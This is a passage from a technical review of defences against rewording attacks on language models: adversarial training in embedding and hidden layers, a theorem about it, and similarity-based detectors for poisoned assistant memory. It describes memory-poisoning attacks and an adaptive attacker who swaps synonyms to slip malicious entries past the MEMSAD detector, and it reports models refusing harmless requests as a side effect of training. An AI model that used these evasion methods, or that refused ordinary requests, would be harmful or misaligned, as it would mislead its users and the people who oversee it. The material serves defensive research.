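Training on paraphrases alone nearly eliminated the paraphrase attack but left the model open to appended strings, while CAT did roughly the opposite. Each method protects mainly against the attacks most like its training data, so testing with only one type of attack can be very misleading. Combining the two methods gave much broader protection, and perturbing the paraphrases worked somewhat better than training on the two kinds of example separately.

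With the same short training schedule, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests when all the balls surrounded the original requests, but on only 22.5% when a tenth of the batches used paraphrases. Preparing all the attack examples in advance with the original model, instead of updating them as the model changed, roughly doubled the attack success rate on both Zephyr and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Ivgi and Berant had already found that fresh examples worked better for training classifiers.

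With only 40 requests, each counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 55% to 82% for the released CAT model and 7% to 29% for the mixed method. The attacks also involve chance. Three runs against the same CAT model gave 70%, 40% and 55%, and the table reports the highest. The mixed method stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. In a larger test of 240 requests, without the slow search for appended strings, the rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for the mixed method. The mixed method's advantage is therefore real, but probably smaller than 70% against 15% suggests.

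The models in the main comparison stored their weights in a compressed four-bit form, which seems to have made them look safer. When *MIXAT* repeated training and testing without compression, the attack success rate rose from 67.5% to 90% for a newly trained CAT model and from 15% to 22.5% for the mixed method. A developer who tests a compressed model and then deploys the full version could overestimate its robustness.

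All of these attacks paraphrase requests or add text to them, so the results bear on synonym swaps only indirectly. A model trained on paraphrases may not easily resist synonym swaps, even though a swap changes less of the text. A synonym attack can search through thousands of combinations for one that the model fails to resist, while a paraphrase attack tries far fewer versions and doesn't choose each word for its effect on the model. Neither *MIXAT* nor Xhonneux and colleagues tested synonym substitution on its own, and a defence's success against one type of attack has so far not reliably predicted its success against others.

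Some of the added robustness comes from refusing more often. *MIXAT* also tested models on 250 harmless requests that look harmful. The original Zephyr model answered 98.8% of them, the released CAT model 50.8% and the mixed method 74.0%. The last figure varied widely with the random seed, from 62.8% to 88.4% across three training runs. On Llama 3 and two larger Qwen models, the mixed method answered only 40% to 47%. Refusing most requests that look dangerous is an effective defence against rewording, but it would frustrate many users.

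### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of the token embeddings. The hope is that these activations represent meaning more directly, so that a small movement there corresponds to a larger change in wording. However, coverage is even harder to check in hidden layers than in token embeddings.

*MIXAT* reports mixed results for LAT. On Llama 3, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the LAT model that its developers had released, compared with 82.5% for CAT and 25% for the mixed method. But the rate was 67.5% for a model retrained with the public LAT code. On Zephyr, one version of LAT left the rate at 97.5%. Another lowered it to 52.5%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. These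 failures may reflect difficulty tuning LAT more than a basic weakness, but they also mean that its robustness doesn't carry over readily from one model to another.

### What the theory proves

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation of why perturbing embeddings might help against attacks on the input. They study a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs (xi, yi), where xi is a vector of real numbers and yi = w · xi, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. The vector w is hidden and differs from prompt to prompt. The model is a linear transformer with one attention layer and no softmax, and it first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix W.

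During training, an adversary moves the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary moves the last M inputs by up to ρ before the model embeds them. Training thus takes place in embedding space and testing in input space, as with CAT. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ1⁴ + … + σd⁴) / (σmin⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

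σ1 to σd are the singular values of W, which describe how strongly W stretches inputs in different directions, and σmin is the smallest. The notation O( ) leaves out constant factors. Raising ε increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. Fu and Wang say this "clearly explains" why CAT defends chatbots against textual attacks.

I think that claims too much, even for the simple model. If every singular value is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, but raising it to 0.05, the radius in their chatbot experiments, changes the denominator only from 1 to 1.00000625. The effect is substantial only when ε is at least comparable to the smallest singular value. The result is also an upper bound, so a lower value does not prove that the true error has fallen.

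The O(1) term remains however large ε becomes. If W stays fixed, the trained model's prediction, as given by the formula, shrinks towards zero as ε grows. An attacker cannot change the output of a model that always predicts zero, but the examples don't affect it either, and its error stays at a constant level. The bound favours this kind of robustness. It also does not reflect the decline that Yang and colleagues observed when they made ε too large.

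Applying the theorem to language takes further steps. Fu and Wang point out that a language model's lookup table can also be written as a matrix multiplication, with each word as a one-hot vector. Replacing any word with any other then moves the input by exactly √2, so a ball of radius √2 contains all the attacker's options. A worst case over the whole ball would also cover the words inside it, so the attacker's ability to move continuously in the theorem is not the main obstacle. But the theorem averages over normally distributed inputs, and one-hot vectors are not normally distributed. It also keeps the number of examples fixed, while a synonym or paraphrase can change the number of tokens.

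The model is another obstacle. A chatbot has softmax attention and many layers, and it fails by giving harmful replies rather than by making regression errors. Even for the linear transformer, Fu and Wang had to replace the training problem with an easier one, whose loss is an upper bound on the original. They have shown that protection can pass from embeddings to inputs in a simplified setting, but this remains unproved for discrete text and real language models.

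Their bound favours embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. They therefore added to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values, and called the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and repeating each attack five times. On Llama 2, the success rate of an attack that appends a string to the request fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6% with ER-CAT. On Vicuna, another chatbot, it rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the quality of ordinary answers recovered considerably. Judges preferred them to those of a fixed reference model 65.1% of the time, up from 36.7% with CAT. On a newer Llama model, however, this win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

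These results only weakly support the theory. ER-CAT also gave the safety part of the objective a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, which alone could explain why some models remained more useful. Varying the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, and Fu and Wang don't report a run with the lower weight and no penalty.

In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT lowered the success rate of the best-known appended-string attack on all six models. On Mistral, it also reduced the success rate of repeated rewriting from 56.0% to 12.2%. Xhonneux and colleagues had found a much smaller fall, from 90% to 77.5%, but the two studies used different versions of Mistral and different training settings. Mistral's win rate on ordinary requests also fell in Fu and Wang's experiment, from 91.0% to 15.8%, so the model may have resisted harmful requests partly because it had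 become worse at following instructions of any kind.

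## Detectors based on embedding similarity

A detector leaves the model unchanged and screens the texts that reach it. MEMSAD, which Gowda published as a preprint in May 2026, screens the entries that an AI assistant writes to its long-term memory. The assistant stores notes from earlier conversations with their embeddings. For each user query, it retrieves the few entries with the highest cosine similarity (five in Gowda's experiments) and gives them to the model. A malicious entry can therefore affect conversations for as long as it stays in the memory.

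An attacker's entry has no effect unless the assistant retrieves it, so the attacker has to make it similar to the intended victim's queries. MEMSAD uses this similarity as a sign of an attack.

### Scoring an entry

The detector keeps a list H of recent queries. For a candidate entry c, its basic score is

s(c) = the maximum over q in H of cos(E(c), E(q))

To set the threshold, the defender computes this score for a sample of ordinary entries (50 in the main experiments) and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The detector rejects any entry that scores above μ + 2σ. With a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.06, for example, the threshold would be 0.47. The version that Gowda tested averages the maximum similarity with the mean similarity to all recent queries, which helps it catch entries written to match many queries moderately well. Scoring an entry takes about a millisecond.

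Useful memories also resemble the user's queries, so the entries most worth keeping are among the most likely to set off a false alarm. Gowda recorded no false alarms in 20 trials with 1,000 ordinary entries each. A normal distribution would put about 2.3% of scores above μ + 2σ, or about 23 entries per trial, so the scores in this test evidently had an unusually short upper tail. In another experiment, Gowda found false-positive rates of 9% to 14% when the calibration queries matched the memory's subject matter, and 95% when they were random. A defender would need a good sample of real queries before relying on the threshold.

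### The coupling argument

Let R(c) be the entry's similarity to the victim's query. If that query is in H and is the one closest to the entry, then s(c) equals R(c), and the detector and the retrieval system use the same number. More generally, suppose that the detection score is D = g(R), where g always rises with R. The chain rule gives

∇D = g′(R) ∇R

The two gradients point in the same direction, so any small continuous movement of the embedding that lowers the detection score D also lowers the retrieval similarity R. Gowda calls this gradient coupling. Conversely, if D does not always rise with R, some vector has a higher R but a lower D than another, and an attacker who could move the embedding freely could move it to the vector with the higher R and lower D.

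Making a malicious entry less similar to the victim's query helps it evade the detector but also makes it less likely to be retrieved. The attacker may still be able to achieve both. Suppose the assistant retrieves the top five entries, the malicious entry has a similarity of 0.50 to the query, the detection threshold is 0.47 and the fifth-best ordinary entry has a similarity of 0.40. Lowering the malicious entry's similarity to 0.45 gets it past the detector, and the assistant still retrieves it. Evasion prevents retrieval only if the similarity needed to reach the top five is at least as high as the detection threshold, which depends on how many relevant entries the memory already holds.

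The averaged score also weakens the theorem, because it isn't a function of R alone. Gowda argues that a movement which lowers the averaged score must also lower the maximum if the gradients of the maximum and the mean do not point too far apart, but this condition is not enough. If the two gradients are equally long and at right angles, which the condition allows, a small movement could raise the maximum by 0.01 and lower the mean by 0.02. The averaged score would then fall by 0.005 while the entry became easier to retrieve. The exact coupling therefore holds only for the maximum, and only if the victim's query, or a very similar one, is already in the list.

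### What the synonym proposition implies

Gowda's proposition about synonyms starts from the limit described earlier, that one swap moves an entry's embedding by at most e. After r swaps turn c into c′,

|R(c′) − R(c)| ≤ r × e

|s(c′) − s(c)| ≤ r × e

As with the reworded search queries earlier, a similarity score can't change by more than the vector moves. The same limit applies to the maximum of several similarity scores, their mean, and the average of the two.

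Gowda infers from this that when e is close to zero, the attacker "evades detection while preserving retrieval rank". The part about evasion does not follow. The proposition limits how far the detection score can fall, so a small e protects the detector. If e were zero, no number of synonym swaps could change the detector's decision about any entry.

Whether the detector is certain to reject an entry after the swaps depends on the entry's margin, the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold before any swaps. Gowda uses e = 0.004, and the largest average number of swaps for any attack was 5.1, so the most the swaps can lower the score, r × e, is about 0.02. An entry with a margin of 0.03 would still be at least 0.01 above the threshold, so the detector would reject it. An entry with a margin of 0.01 could end up 0.01 below the threshold, but the proposition does not show that it will,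 since the swaps might lower the score by less than the maximum or even raise it.

Gowda attributes the weakness to synonym swaps being discrete jumps, to which a theorem about gradients does not apply. But if D = g(R), the two scores rise and fall together between any two vectors, however the attacker gets from one to the other, so a swap that lowers the basic score also lowers the retrieval similarity. Like the continuous movement from 0.50 to 0.45, the swap succeeds because the entry started only a little above the threshold and had more similarity than it needed.

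The margin calculation is only as accurate as its value for e. In Gowda's test, the entries from one attack needed 3.8 swaps on average. At 0.004 per swap, that could change the score by at most 0.015, but the reported change was 0.02. Unless rounding explains the difference, some swaps moved the embedding by more than 0.004. Koomullil gives an example in which one synonym shifts a query's embedding by 0.35 when the decision margin is only 0.10. With e = 0.35, a single swap could cross a margin of 0.3.

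A defender who has proved a value for e and limits r can lower the threshold by r × e. The detector will then still reject every entry that it would have rejected before the swaps, but it will also raise a false alarm for each ordinary entry that scores between the new threshold and the old one. As a rough indication, in Gowda's tests on a memory of 200 entries, lowering the threshold from two standard deviations above the mean to one raised detection of the hardest attack from 40% to 80%, and false positives from 0% to 10%.

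### What the evasion test measured

Gowda tested three attacks from earlier research. AgentPoison requires direct write access to the memory and takes effect when a query contains a trigger phrase. MINJA plants entries through ordinary queries that the assistant stores automatically, and InjecMEM needs only one interaction. The adaptive attacker knew the detector's settings and swapped words in each entry, using a list of just over 60 synonym pairs, to find the version with the lowest detection score that the assistant would still retrieve.

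After the swaps, 80% to 100% of the entries evaded detection, though many had also evaded it without any swaps. The assistant retrieved the entries as often as before. The table shows the evasion rates alongside the detection rates in the main experiment, and the results of a separate comparison in the preprint's appendices. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Main experiment: detected before swaps | Evasion test: undetected after swaps | Appendix: detected before swaps | Appendix: detected after swaps |
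|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MINJA | 40 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| InjecMEM | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The detection rates in the main experiment come from plain calibration, in which the list of recent queries contains no trigger phrases. If the evasion test also used plain calibration, synonym substitution raised the undetected share from 60% to 80% for MINJA (about two of ten entries) and from 80% to 100% for InjecMEM (about three of 15). For AgentPoison, the share was 100% both before and after substitution.

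The appendix comparison used triggered calibration for AgentPoison, in which the recent queries included the trigger phrase. The detector then caught every AgentPoison entry, with or without synonym swaps. Gowda never states which calibration the evasion test used. According to a plot caption in the appendices, the detector caught all the original entries and synonym swaps produced the 80% to 100% evasion, but this matches neither the main experiment nor the appendix comparison. For MINJA, the detector caught 20% of the altered entries in the evasion test and 80% in the appendix comparison.

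The margins explain the AgentPoison results fairly well. Its entries had a similarity of about 0.45 to plain queries, below the threshold of about 0.48, so they passed without synonym substitution. Their similarity to triggered queries was about 0.78, well above the threshold of about 0.43. The averaged score is somewhat lower than the maximum, but the margin was probably still many times the 0.02 that synonym swaps could remove. On these figures, synonym substitution made no difference to the most effective of the attacks under either calibration. The defender's main difficulty is obtaining triggered queries, because the attacker has no reason to use the trigger phrase before the malicious entry is in the memory.

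Gowda also gives a condition that is supposed to guarantee detection, which is that the malicious entry must be more similar to the victim's query than the closest ordinary entry is, by a large enough margin. MINJA entries reportedly still met this condition after the swaps, with a gap of 0.13 where 0.08 was enough, yet 80% of them evaded detection. The proof assumes that the closest ordinary entry already scores at or near the threshold, and nothing in the calibration ensures this.

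The setting was also artificial, with a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences. The assistant retrieved a malicious entry for all of the triggered AgentPoison queries, but for only 14% of queries under MINJA and 7% under InjecMEM, so the swaps could not reduce retrieval much in those two cases. When Gowda built part of the memory from encyclopedia passages and asked factual questions, MINJA's retrieval rate rose to 58%. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, likewise caution that MINJA's original success rate of 70% came from idealised conditions. Detection also varied with the encoder, from none of the unaltered InjecMEM entries to all of them across six encoders.

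### Adding character-level features

Since synonyms are spelled differently, a detector based on spelling might detect swaps that barely change an embedding. Gowda's extended detector, MEMSAD+, counts short sequences of characters in the candidate entry and compares their frequencies with those in ordinary entries using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical. MEMSAD+ rejects an entry if either this divergence or the embedding score exceeds its own threshold.

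For InjecMEM, the extra test raised detection of synonym-altered entries from 0% to 40%, and of the originals from 20% to 60%. It did not change the detection rates for the other two attacks. Every rate in this comparison is a multiple of 20%, which is consistent with a test of only five entries per attack, so the evidence is weak.

Gowda reports no false-positive rate for MEMSAD+. Because either test can reject an entry, the combined rate must be at least as high as the higher of the two tests' rates, and it could be as high as their sum. Ordinary notes that contain code, foreign names or another language could easily cause false alarms. Without the false-positive rate, nobody can tell whether the 40% reflects a better detector or one that rejects more entries of every kind.

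The accompanying proposition offers limited protection. It limits how much each swap can lower the character score, just as the earlier proposition does for the embedding score. Gowda notes that this limit is typically much larger than e, so an entry needs a larger margin to be safe. The attacker in the test chose swaps only for their effect on the embedding score. An attacker who considered both scores might do better, although fewer swaps from a single list of synonyms will satisfy both tests.

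### Other similarity filters under paraphrase

Research on related detectors suggests that rewording affects similarity scores unevenly. *PTEB* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase the texts in standard tests of embedding models. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets, although people rated the paraphrases as very similar to the originals. Whole-sentence paraphrases can change embeddings enough to affect performance, and a value of e measured on single synonyms gives little information about their effect.

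*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) tests a detector with a different purpose, which is to find copied system prompts (a developer's instructions to a chatbot) by comparing chatbots' outputs. A language model reworded the copied prompts by swapping synonyms, reorganising the text or rewriting it completely. Even after complete rewrites, the detector scored at least 0.889 on all six benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, synonym swaps raised the score from 0.862 to 0.966, though this may be partly noise because each test used 50 queries. However, the rewrites were not designed to evade the detector. When the researchers added an instruction about style to the prompt, the score on another benchmark fell from 0.978 to 0.547. A detector that withstands ordinary paraphrase may therefore still fail against changes chosen to evade it.

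Some filters compare retrieved documents with one another instead of with queries. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups the documents by embedding and removes suspicious groups. Across three attacks and three datasets, malicious documents were closer to one another than to ordinary ones in 896 of 900 cases, and in 862 cases a clustering algorithm put all the malicious documents in one group. Synonym swaps that barely move the embeddings would leave such a group largely intact, so the stability that worries Gowda would help these filters. But a single malicious document doesn't form a group, and these counts don't cover attackers who try to spread their documents out.

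Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a defence that combines clustering in more than one embedding space, a filter for the typical structure of malicious passages, and a language model that checks whether the evidence is consistent. Their attacker paraphrased to get past the structural filter. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, adding the consistency check cut the attack's success rate from 32.0% to 15.0% but took 16 to 19 seconds per query. Because the paraphrasing targeted the structural filter, the result doesn't show how well the clustering would withstand an attack aimed at it.

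### Signals that do not depend on wording

Another defence is to have a language model check each entry before the assistant stores it. In a test by Gowda, GPT-4o-mini identified every malicious entry and flagged none of 50 ordinary ones, taking about 1.2 seconds per entry. The malicious entries were easy to detect because they contained blunt commands, and Gowda expects that politer wording could get past the model.

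The memory system can also rewrite entries itself. Mem0, a commercial memory system, uses a language model to rewrite what it stores. This lowered AgentPoison's retrieval rate from 100% to 0%, probably because the attack depends on exact wording. InjecMEM's rate fell only from 7% to 5%. Its entries use broad, generic language, which would largely survive a rewrite that keeps the meaning.

Other defences use evidence that a synonym cannot change. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) examines the metadata of stored entries, on the grounds that coordinated attacks leave traces there that content-only detectors miss. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) monitors the assistant's actions. In the systems Leong studied, a successful attack had to make the assistant look up a stored fact and then send an email, a sequence that rarely occurred in harmless sessions.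 Rewording the entry does not remove the need for either step. The method works only where the assistant looks up its memories through a tool whose use the defender can observe, and it catches the attack when the assistant acts on the entry, long after MEMSAD could have rejected it.
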